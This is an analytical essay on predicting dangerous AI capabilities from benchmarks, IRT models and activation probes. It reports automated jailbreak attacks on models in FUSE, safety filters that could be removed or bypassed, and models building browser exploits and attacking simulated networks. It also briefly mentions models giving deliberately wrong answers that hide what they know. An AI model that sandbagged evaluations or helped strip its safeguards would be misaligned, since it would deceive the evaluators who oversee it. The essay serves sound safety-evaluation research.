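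Anthropic reports separate tests for biology and hacking, and the scores changed by very different amounts between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On two long virology tasks, scores rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94. On a virology test that includes images, the score rose from 0.483 to 0.574, compared with an expert average of 0.221. There was no such progress on a task that involved designing DNA fragments. Both models could produce fragments that assembled correctly or fragments that evaded screening by synthesis companies, but neither could reliably produce fragments that did both.

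Exploit development changed far more. Opus 4.6 turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this task into a formal test with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. To forecast both results from a general index, Anthropic would have needed to know in advance that performance was about to rise steeply on the Firefox task but not on the DNA-design task.

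Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes on the Firefox test relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic also ran a version without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better on that version than on the original. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet identified the two bugs as promising and focused on them but could not finish the exploit, and that it explored more widely when they were absent. A score on an agent task can therefore depend on which approach a model tries first as well as on its ability.

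### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so defenders want to know how soon such models will match today's best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that their colleagues Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated the lag in October at six to seven months. They based this range on the Cyber ECI, where the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

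If hacking ability followed general ability, open-weight models should lag by about the same amount on both indices. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months on the general index, which suggests that open-weight models are relatively weak at hacking. CAISI's June results for GLM-5.2 suggest the reverse. CAISI matched the model's overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The two organisations used different benchmarks, models and dates, so a difference of two or three months between general and cyber lags may be within measurement error.

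In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger discrepancy between results on short hacking tasks and long ones. AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks covering specific skills and on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it was released. A forecast from the short tasks would have ranked DeepSeek's model too high on the evaluation that more closely resembles a real attack.

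AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it doesn't persist in long tasks. Its other simulations gave broadly similar results. GLM-5.2 showed a smaller gap of the same kind, matching Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but the older Opus 4.5 on the network.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed the model's overall hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete attack. It often completed the early stages but failed to finish. This zero is not clear evidence of a break from the index, because models of quite different ability get the same score on a test this hard. Epoch's collection of results also lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro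 and Meta's Muse Spark, and only 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

Ability estimates also depend on how much computing the evaluator allows. Lyptus Research measured models' time horizons for hacking, in hours of human work. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The researchers put the doubling time at 5.7 months, so the larger budget raised the horizon as much as about ten months of progress would. That is more than the estimated gap between open and closed models. A general index based on small budgets could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker willing to use more tokens would get from the same model.

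A lag in months also doesn't show whether the trailing model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An index value of 160 doesn't show whether a model can do this, so someone has to test it on the task.

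### Knowledge, refusal and severity in FUSE

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks in three ways:

- Knowledge is an IRT ability estimate from 3,773 four-choice science questions.
- Defence is a score from 0 to 100 for how well a model holds out when an automated attacker pushes it over five rounds of conversation.
- Severity is a score from 0 to 100 for how complete and usable a model's answers to risky questions are. Only answers in which the model complies count.

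The three measures correlated only weakly to moderately across the models.

| Pair | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Defence and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

Only the correlation of 0.47 between knowledge and severity is much help in judging whether one dangerous capability predicts another, so the figures as a whole are weak evidence that dangerous capabilities don't go together. Knowledge is a capability, but defence is mostly a propensity combined with the developer's filters, because a model that refuses may still have exactly the knowledge the attacker wants. Severity is partly a capability, since a model can't write a usable protocol without understanding it, but it also reflects how much detail the model tends to give.

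The interval around the correlation of about 0.47 runs from slightly negative to very strong. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.1 would take more than 200 independent models, and these 12 come from only four families. Severity scores also varied little, from 69 to 78, and depended on an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini. Three human experts ranked individual answers in a similar but far from identical order (a correlation of 0.63). The judge also favoured GPT models relative to five alternative judges. Such noise lowers a correlation, so the true link between knowledge and severity may be stronger than 0.47.

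The evidence that knowledge doesn't determine defence is firmer. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 differed by only 0.01 units in average knowledge, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2. Part of that gap comes from filtering outside the model. Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68% of turns, which Jin and colleagues counted as successful defence. When they kept only the conversations with no empty replies, its defence score was 69.4. A company could remove or bypass that filter without changing the model's capabilities.

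*FUSE* also reports a result that supports prediction from general ability. Most of its knowledge questions cover ordinary science, and only 304 concern specific hazards. The models ranked in nearly the same order on those 304 questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. The hazard questions are 8% of the full set, and this overlap inflates the correlation only slightly. Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the hazard questions, so the full set slightly overstates most models' hazardous knowledge. Since 265 of the 304 questions are about chemistry, the result gives little information about biology. It also compares only quiz scores and does not test whether the models could use what they know.

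### When training breaks the link

Correlations between general and hazardous ability come from models trained in broadly similar ways. A developer can break them by deliberately removing hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues, who built the WMDP quiz, also developed an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous topics. On one open model with 7 billion parameters, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only about one point, so an evaluator who predicted the biology score from MMLU would have overestimated it by about 30 points.

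Developers can also leave the material out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but performed about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted substantial further training on the missing material, though they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. Filtering therefore lowers a model's unaided ability, which is all a quiz measures, more than its ability to help someone who already has the right documents.

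A statistical predictor doesn't automatically account for such a change. Suppose general and hazardous ability correlate at 0.9 among ordinary models and both have a standard deviation of 1. For a model 1.5 units above average in general ability, the predicted hazardous ability is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a standard error of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. If filtering has lowered the true value to −1, the prediction is more than five standard errors too high. Calibrating on more unfiltered models would reduce the predictor's estimated uncertainty without correcting this error.

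A few direct questions about the removed topic would reveal the problem. If the predicted score is 80% but the model is guessing among four options, it will get two or three out of ten questions right on average. A model with a true success rate of 80% would get four or fewer right less than 1% of the time. A low score wouldn't prove that the knowledge is missing, because refusals and deliberate wrong answers can also lower the score.

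*FUSE* shows how hard it is to recognise such a case from outside. Claude Opus 4.8 answered more chemistry questions correctly than the older Opus 4.5 (78.6% against 71.2%) but fewer biology questions (78.4% against 84.7%). The drop in estimated biology ability is several times its standard error. Anthropic might have removed some biological knowledge, or a filter might have blocked more biology questions, which would lower accuracy because Jin and colleagues scored empty replies as wrong. The published scores can't separate these explanations. Either way, a forecast that the newer model would score higher in both subjects would have been wrong about biology.

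When a model is specialised in a hazardous field, the opposite error occurs and general benchmarks underestimate the danger. GLM-5.2 may be a mild example. CAISI considered it probably the strongest open-weight model at coding, including hacking, and rated it higher relative to closed models on cyber ability than on overall ability. Prediction is therefore hardest for models with unusual training, and developers have most reason to run the hazardous tests directly on those models.

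### The 2025 forecast of Cybench scores

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best agents would still be failing a substantial share of these challenges at the start of 2026. They extrapolated a measure of general ability from models' release dates, then used a fitted S-shaped curve to convert that ability into a Cybench score. The method therefore assumed that success at hacking tasks follows general ability, which is the question here.

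In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the challenges it was tested on, out of 40, in all ten attempts at each. The forecast seems to have been too low, though the comparison isn't exact because five challenges were left out and the result came a few months after the target date. Anthropic had also corrected its grading after finding that it had marked some successful answers as failures. Similar errors in older results would make past models look weaker than they were and lower a forecast based on them.

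Cybench scores may have exceeded the forecast because general ability rose faster than the forecasters expected, or because the scores rose faster than general ability. The final score alone doesn't show which happened, so the forecast error is not strong evidence against a link between general ability and hacking. A good check would be to put the general ability that models actually reached into the old curve and compare the scores it predicts with the real ones.

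Cybench can no longer measure progress at the frontier, and Anthropic now relies more on tests with real software because it considers the benchmark insufficiently informative about frontier models. External testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. No earlier frontier model had done so. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small networks with weak security. Correctly forecasting a score of 100% on Cybench would not have been enough to predict the network attack.

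### Predicting human uplift by regression

For biological weapons, developers mainly want to predict how much a model would help a person. The roughly twice-yearly human trials that METR proposes could supply the data for a regression on benchmark scores. Each trial gives one data point: the benchmark score x of the models used, and the measured uplift y. The analyst fits

y = α + βx + error

and uses the line to estimate uplift for a new model from its benchmark score, without a new trial. A convenient choice for y is the logarithm of the success rate with models divided by the success rate without, so that 0 means no uplift and 0.69 means a doubling.

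The trouble is the noise in each trial. The interval for that ratio in the trial by Hong and colleagues (0.24 to 2.62) corresponds to a standard error of about 0.61 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose METR's proposal yields five such trials, with benchmark scores spaced one unit apart, and a developer wants a prediction for a new model one unit beyond the strongest. The standard error of the prediction is

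0.61 × √(1/5 + 3²/10) ≈ 0.64

where 3 is the new model's distance from the average score, and 10 is the sum of the squared distances for the five trials. If the line predicts a doubling of success, the 95% interval runs from a reduction to 0.57 times the baseline to a sevenfold increase. This assumes that the relationship really is a straight line. At $1.9 million per trial and two trials a year, the data would cost $9.5 million and take two and a half years to collect, by which time models would have moved on.

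Counting completed intermediate steps, or testing computer-based work, would give more precise data points because these successes are more common than full success. But the regression would then predict progress on those measures, and the analyst would still have to show that this progress leads to a finished product.

A regression that is precise for quizzes could still fail to predict success in laboratory work. Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and the manual skill to carry it out. With the internet alone, the novice finds a correct plan half the time, and a model raises this to 90%. If the novice succeeds in carrying out a correct plan only 10% of the time, overall success rises from 5% to 9%. A model with a perfect quiz score could not raise it above 10% unless it also improved the novice's handling of cells and equipment. A regression fitted to computer-based tasks, where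 the model can do much of the work itself, would greatly overestimate the gain in laboratory success.

Quiz scores also overstate how much knowledge reaches the user. Jin and colleagues note that recognising the right answer among four options is easier than recalling it unprompted, and a novice in the lab can't give the model four options to choose from. The novice also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it, and judge whether the advice makes sense.

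Quiz scores also vary less and less between models. SecureBio reports that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines. Once most new models score near the top of a quiz, a regression on those scores will predict nearly the same uplift for all of them, even if some are much better at guiding a beginner through a failed experiment. Benchmarks that test this kind of help, using questions and photographs from novices, would probably predict uplift better than harder quizzes, but trials would still have to confirm this.

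## Predicting success from a model's internal activations

The forecasts covered so far are all based on a model's answers. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also record its activations while it processes a question and use them to predict whether it will succeed. If these predictions are accurate enough, the evaluator could estimate the model's score on a hazardous task without letting it write a dangerous answer.

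### Building the probe

Researchers build an activation probe for predicting success in four steps:

1. Give the model a set of training questions and record its activations at the end of each prompt, before it writes anything.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a linear map from the activations to the marks.
4. Give the model new questions, stop it before it answers, and apply the map to the new activations.

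A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. Researchers usually fit a separate map at each layer and keep the one that works best on questions set aside for that purpose.

The simplest map uses two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations over the questions a model got right and, separately, over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w. If m is the midpoint between the averages, a new question with activations h gets the score

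(h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, −1) and m = (2, 1.5). A new question with activation (2.5, 1) scores (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) / √5, or about 0.67. The positive score means its activation is more like those from questions the model got right.

Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which gives a probability of success, σ(w · h + c). Averaging these probabilities over a benchmark's items gives a predicted score. Most studies report AUROC, which depends only on whether the probe ranks solved questions above failed ones, so adding 1 to the log odds of every prediction would leave the AUROC unchanged but could raise the predicted benchmark score by more than 20 points.

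A linear probe needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 questions worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

### What a probe saves on a hazardous task

An evaluator using a trained probe runs the model only on the prompt, so the model produces no dangerous answer to grade, store or leak. How much work this saves depends on how the evaluator would otherwise score the task. Reflection AI scored the WMDP chemistry questions by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the labels A to D, so the models wrote no text in that test either. A probe would save almost no work there, but much more on tasks with long answers, such as writing a laboratory protocol.

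The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights, or at least its activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for open-weight models, but outside testers using a company's ordinary API usually can't.

The harder requirement is a set of scored answers for training. These are easy to collect for a quiz, because models rarely refuse WMDP questions, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). For tasks with dangerous answers, the evaluator has to let the model attempt at least some of the tasks. If the model refuses and the evaluator marks the refusals as failures, the probe may learn to predict refusal instead of inability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues saw something similar when they counted "I don't know" replies as wrong answers. The questions that prompted those replies got lower probe scores than questions the model tried to answer and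 got wrong.

Successes may also be very rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from as few as 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. This is encouraging for hazardous tasks with many failures and few successes, but a probe may find success harder to learn than spam, since a model can succeed at different tasks for unrelated reasons.

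### Results on mathematics and code

The most detailed study of such probes is by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained linear probes on open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and programming tasks. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.70 or higher in 11 of 15 combinations of model and setting.

Part of that accuracy comes from the wording of the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a predictor that used only the frequencies of words in the prompt. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.58 to 0.72, usually well below that of the probes. On programming tasks, it reached 0.83 to 0.86 for three small models, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for the probes. An evaluator should therefore compare any probe with a predictor that uses only the text, which takes less compute and doesn't need the model's weights.

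In the study's most worrying result, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high increased its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the average AUROC of its probes from 0.78 to 0.64. If activations at the end of the prompt predict success less well when a model reasons for longer, probes would be least useful for the strongest models.

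The results for individual benchmarks make the fall look less serious. The average covers the first three rows of this table.

| Benchmark | Test questions | AUROC, low effort | AUROC, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 30 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| AMC (competition problems, not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

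About four-fifths of the fall comes from AIME. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC depends on how the probe ranked just two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The decline on AMC is more convincing because that test is much larger.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovered much of the lost performance, with an average score of 0.76 at high effort. That recovery also depends on AIME, where the network scored 0.86. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

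#### Human difficulty and the model's own difficulty

The AMC problems come with difficulty values estimated by item response theory (IRT) from secondary-school students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict these values and another to predict how often the model itself solves each problem. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the success-rate correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort.

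Some of this gap probably comes from noise in the success rates. The team sampled only five answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, so a problem that it solves 80% of the time would get five correct answers about a third of the time. But noise can't explain all of the gap, because the correlation was only 0.64 for two smaller models, each sampled 50 times.

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, only how difficult a task is for the model matters. A probe that mostly tracks human difficulty would underestimate a model on tasks that are hard for people but easy for the model. The probes did contain some information about the model, since at every level of effort they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on AMC better than the students' difficulty values did.

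### Following a model through training

Developers could save more time by reusing one probe across a model's checkpoints. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested whether a probe trained on an early checkpoint still works on later ones. They used the open model OLMo3-7B and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

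The paper's best probe is a small transformer (the type of neural network that language models use) that runs alongside the main model. Each of its layers combines the previous layer's output with the main model's activations at the same depth, and the last layer gives a probability of success. At one checkpoint it had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for linear probes. A probe trained on the main model's checkpoint at 200,000 steps still reached 0.75 on the final checkpoint, more than 1.2 million steps later. Results were similar for a different model, Apertus-8B.

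The poor result for linear probes seems to conflict with what Lugoloobi and colleagues found. On MATH, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.47 for OLMo3-7B, while Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.77 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. One likely reason is that Liu, Lun and colleagues averaged the predictions from every layer, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues chose the best layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers predict success poorly, so including them in the average would lower the AUROC. The 0.58 is therefore weak evidence against linear probes in general.

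#### Time saved

Evaluating a base-model checkpoint took about 3 minutes with the probe instead of 47. Preparing the probe took 8.4 hours, mostly to generate and score answers to the training questions, so the method saves time from about the twelfth checkpoint. For a version of OLMo that reasons at length, each evaluation was 232 times faster, but collecting the training answers took 112 hours. On a hazardous task, those answers would be the dangerous outputs that the evaluator hoped to avoid, though only one checkpoint would have to produce them.

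#### Good rankings and wrong levels

Liu, Lun and colleagues also damaged one checkpoint on purpose by adding random noise to its weights, to see whether the probe would notice.

| Version | Real average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The real score fell by 20.6 points and the predicted score by only 6. AUROC on the worst version was still 0.76, because the probe still ranked questions that were easier for the model above harder ones. A developer watching for a dangerous capability would be looking for a rise, and a probe that understated rises as much as this one understated the fall could miss a model crossing a threshold. The team didn't test a sudden improvement. But on Apertus-8B, the earliest probe's probabilities became less accurate, though its rankings stayed useful. Its squared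 error grew from 0.080 on its own checkpoint to 0.138 on the last one, where a newly trained probe had an error of 0.109.

Liu, Lun and colleagues compared their probe with running 2% of each benchmark's questions, and report that the probe generally estimated the overall score with less error. On MMLU, its error was 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 for the subset. HumanEval has only 164 questions, so a 2% subset contains at most three, and any reasonable method should beat an estimate based on so few. A comparison with a well-chosen short test of a few dozen questions would be more informative.

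The benchmark closest to hazardous science was GPQA, with graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Probes for the two further-trained versions of OLMo reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.68 on 98 GPQA test questions.

All these predictions concern single questions whose full text is in the prompt. In a hacking exercise, the model learns most of what it needs by exploring the target system. Activations recorded at the start can't reflect a weakness the model hasn't found yet, so I expect predictions to be less accurate on agent tasks.

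### Transfer between topics

An evaluator could avoid generating dangerous training answers by training the probe on harmless questions and applying it to hazardous ones. This works only if activations are related to success in the same way for both kinds of question.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on five other kinds of question. They compared the probes with classifiers given only the text of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

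| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did slightly better on trivia for most models but much worse on most new topics. The activations therefore contain information about the model's own knowledge that the wording of the question doesn't. That information was nearly useless on GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.63 to 0.77 by training on GSM8K directly. Activations can therefore help there too, but the useful direction seems to be different.

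Probes can fail to transfer even within mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 0.79 compared with 0.85.

How well a probe transfers to a new dataset also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. On a new dataset, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of this margin. The probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than constant guessing, although Gemma's probe had the largest margin of the three on its own datasets.

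Training probes on several topics at once may help them work on new datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets. Training on three datasets raised the score on an unseen dataset by 23 to 42 points for three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points for older GPT-2 models.

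A probe trained on varied harmless science questions might therefore work on a quiz about hazardous biology, which mostly requires recalling facts. Given the failure on GSM8K, it is much less likely to work on tasks such as designing DNA fragments. None of these studies tested either case.

### Transfer between models

A probe trained on one model normally doesn't work on another, because the two models' activations are lists of different lengths and the same position represents different things in each. To reuse a probe, researchers map both models' activations into shared coordinates.

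One way to apply one model's probe to another model is to describe each activation by how it relates to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses these relations as coordinates. On MATH, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.780 after calibration, 0.038 below a probe trained on the target model in the same coordinates. This is a strong result, but the probe used partly written solutions, not just the question. On a hazardous task, the model would therefore have started writing the dangerous answer before the probe could predict whether it would succeed.

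In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead trained small adapters that translate each model's activations into a common space and back. They fitted shared probes on four models and applied them to a fifth, whose adapters needed only unlabelled text for training. Average AUROC was 0.96 on the new model and 0.97 on the original four. They included only models that passed a compatibility check, which the excluded models failed by a wide margin.

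Those probes identified properties of the text that are the same for every model, such as whether it was about mathematics or expressed a positive sentiment. Success also depends on the model, because one model may solve a problem that another fails. Kim and colleagues train the adapters to place the same text at nearly the same point whichever model processes it. If the adapters did this perfectly, a probe in the common space would predict the same chance of success for every model. It could learn which questions are generally hard, but not which model is more capable.

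Probes don't always transfer between models, even for simple labels. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but needed retraining to work on those about code or language.

### Adding a probe to an IRT model

A probe doesn't have to replace a short test. An evaluator could use its output as one more indicator of the latent ability θ.

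Suppose a model answers a few items, and the evaluator also applies a probe to a fixed set of items that the model doesn't answer. Let r be the average log odds of success that the probe predicts for those items. A simple assumption is that r rises in a straight line with ability:

r = c + λθ + error

where the error is normally distributed with standard deviation τ. If pᵢ is the IRT chance of passing item i, and xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the joint likelihood is

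L(θ) = ∏ pᵢ^xᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ) × (1/τ) e^(−(r − c − λθ)² / (2τ²))

The product covers the answered items, and the last factor covers the probe. To estimate c, λ and τ, the evaluator needs scored answers and probe results from the same earlier models. The probe then adds λ²/τ² to the Fisher information.

In the earlier worked example, three answers gave an estimate of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.65. If c = 0, λ = 1 and τ = 0.8, and the probe gives r = 1.2, the estimate rises to 0.68 and the standard error falls to 0.50. The probe contributes about 1.56 units of information, about as much as six well-matched items with a discrimination of 1.

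#### What would have to hold

The new model must have the same values of c, λ and τ as the models used in calibration. The experiment with added noise shows how this assumption could fail. In log odds, the real score fell by 0.88 and the predicted score by 0.24, giving a slope of about 0.28. If an evaluator assumed a slope of 1 for such a probe, a model with an ability of 2 would get a result of about 0.56 and look much weaker than it is. Using the correct slope would remove this bias, but with the same τ the probe would add only about 0.12 units of information.

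The probe also has to provide evidence beyond the answers themselves. If the evaluator trains it on the new model's answers and then uses the same answers in the IRT part, the likelihood counts them twice. The evaluator could instead train the probe on separate items, which requires more scored answers, or transfer it from another model, which adds the risks described above.

A probe's errors can also be shared across all of a model's results. Suppose the evaluator treats the results on 100 items as independent, each with an error of 2. Their average would appear to have an error of only 0.2 and to provide 25 units of information. But if the probe overestimates this model's success on every item, with a typical shared error of 0.8, the results provide at most 1.56 units, however many items the evaluator adds. Only data from many different models can show how large the shared error is.

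#### Published work

The closest published likelihood is Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model, though they did not use activations. It assumes that right-or-wrong answers and option probabilities have the same average at any given ability. An evaluator could also enter a probe's predicted probability as a fractional answer. But a probe that predicts 46% when the AI model scores 29% violates that assumption, so the separate slope λ seems safer.

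Lugoloobi and colleagues compared IRT and probes as ways to choose which model should answer each question, but did not combine them. On MATH, both methods could match the 92% accuracy of their most expensive model, but the probe-based method cost about $13 and the IRT-based one about $39.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have combined activation probes with IRT on hazardous tasks. The closest work on hazardous material is *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It compared copies of three small Qwen models that received only safety training with copies that were trained on 1,000 harmful examples before safety training. Both groups refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers translated the models' intermediate activations into lists of 20 words and counted the words that named harmful goals or methods. The copies with earlier harmful training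 generally had more of these words, and they returned to harmful answers faster after further harmful training.

The differences were small, at most about 0.1 extra words per list when averaged over the middle and later layers. Yang and colleagues measured which concepts are active when a model refuses, not whether the model could carry out the task. A model asked about phishing can have "phishing" among its active concepts and still be unable to write a convincing phishing message. To test a success probe on hazardous tasks, researchers would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a secure place to collect its answers, and experts to score them.

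## Questions that work differently for different models

IRT assumes that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every model. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder or easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. A short test that contains such items can underestimate one developer's models and overestimate another's.

### Telling DIF from a difference in ability

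A gap in pass rates isn't enough to show DIF. Suppose 30 models from company A and 30 from company B attempt the same item.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models that pass | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Weak models that pass | 4 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| All models | 67% | 53% |

Strong models pass this item 80% of the time and weak models 40%, whichever company made them. Company A does better overall only because a larger share of its models are strong, so the item has no differential item functioning (DIF). It would have DIF if only 5 of company B's 10 strong models and 3 of its 20 weak ones passed, instead of the expected 8 in each group.

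Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found unequal scores without detectable differential item functioning (DIF). On HarmBench, closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507, but no item showed a significant difference between closed and open-weight models of equal estimated refusal ability.

When no item in a test has DIF, the test has measurement invariance. For every group and every level of ability,

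P(answers | θ, group) = P(answers | θ)

To look for DIF, an evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Choose anchor items, which are items believed to work the same way for both groups.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the anchors.
3. Compare the groups' success on the suspect item at equal ability.
4. Correct for the number of items tested, because checking 398 fair items at the 5% level would produce about 20 false alarms.

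Three methods are common for the comparison in step 3. The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts models into ability bands and combines the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(R₁W₂ / N) / Σ(W₁R₂ / N)

For each band, R₁ and W₁ are the numbers of right and wrong answers from the first group, R₂ and W₂ are those from the second group, and N is the number of models. In the table, the ratio is 1, which means no DIF. With the lower pass rates for company B, it would be 3.9.

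Logistic regression uses ability as a continuous number instead of bands:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

where g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ differs from zero, the item favours one group, and if β₃ does, the advantage changes with ability.

A likelihood-ratio test fits the IRT model twice, first with the same a and b for both groups and then with separate values for each. If separate values improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the item has DIF.

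The size of a shift is easiest to see at a discrimination of 1. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. If the item is 1.14 units harder for that model's group, the chance falls to σ(−1.14), or about 24%. (These units of log odds are called logits.)

The procedure's weak point is the choice of anchors, because an evaluator needs fair items to find the unfair ones. The usual remedy is purification, which starts with all the items as anchors, drops those with the most DIF, re-estimates ability from the rest and repeats. Purification can't find a bias that affects every item equally. If all the items are 1.14 logits harder for one group, the data look the same as if that group's ability were 1.14 logits lower.

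### The same questions in other languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tests for DIF between English and translated versions of two benchmarks. The same models, about 100 in all, answered MGSM (school mathematics) in 11 languages and Global MMLU in seven, so the groups compared are languages. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages.

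On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items functioned differently from their English versions. The mean absolute shift was 1.14 logits for MGSM and 1.50 logits for MMLU. For Swahili, 69% of the tested MMLU items functioned differently.

The shifts are too large to be mostly noise. With 100 models, random error alone would produce an average shift of only about 0.2 logits on an item of medium difficulty. However, the percentages leave out the anchors, which were the most stable items. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all MGSM items would be affected.

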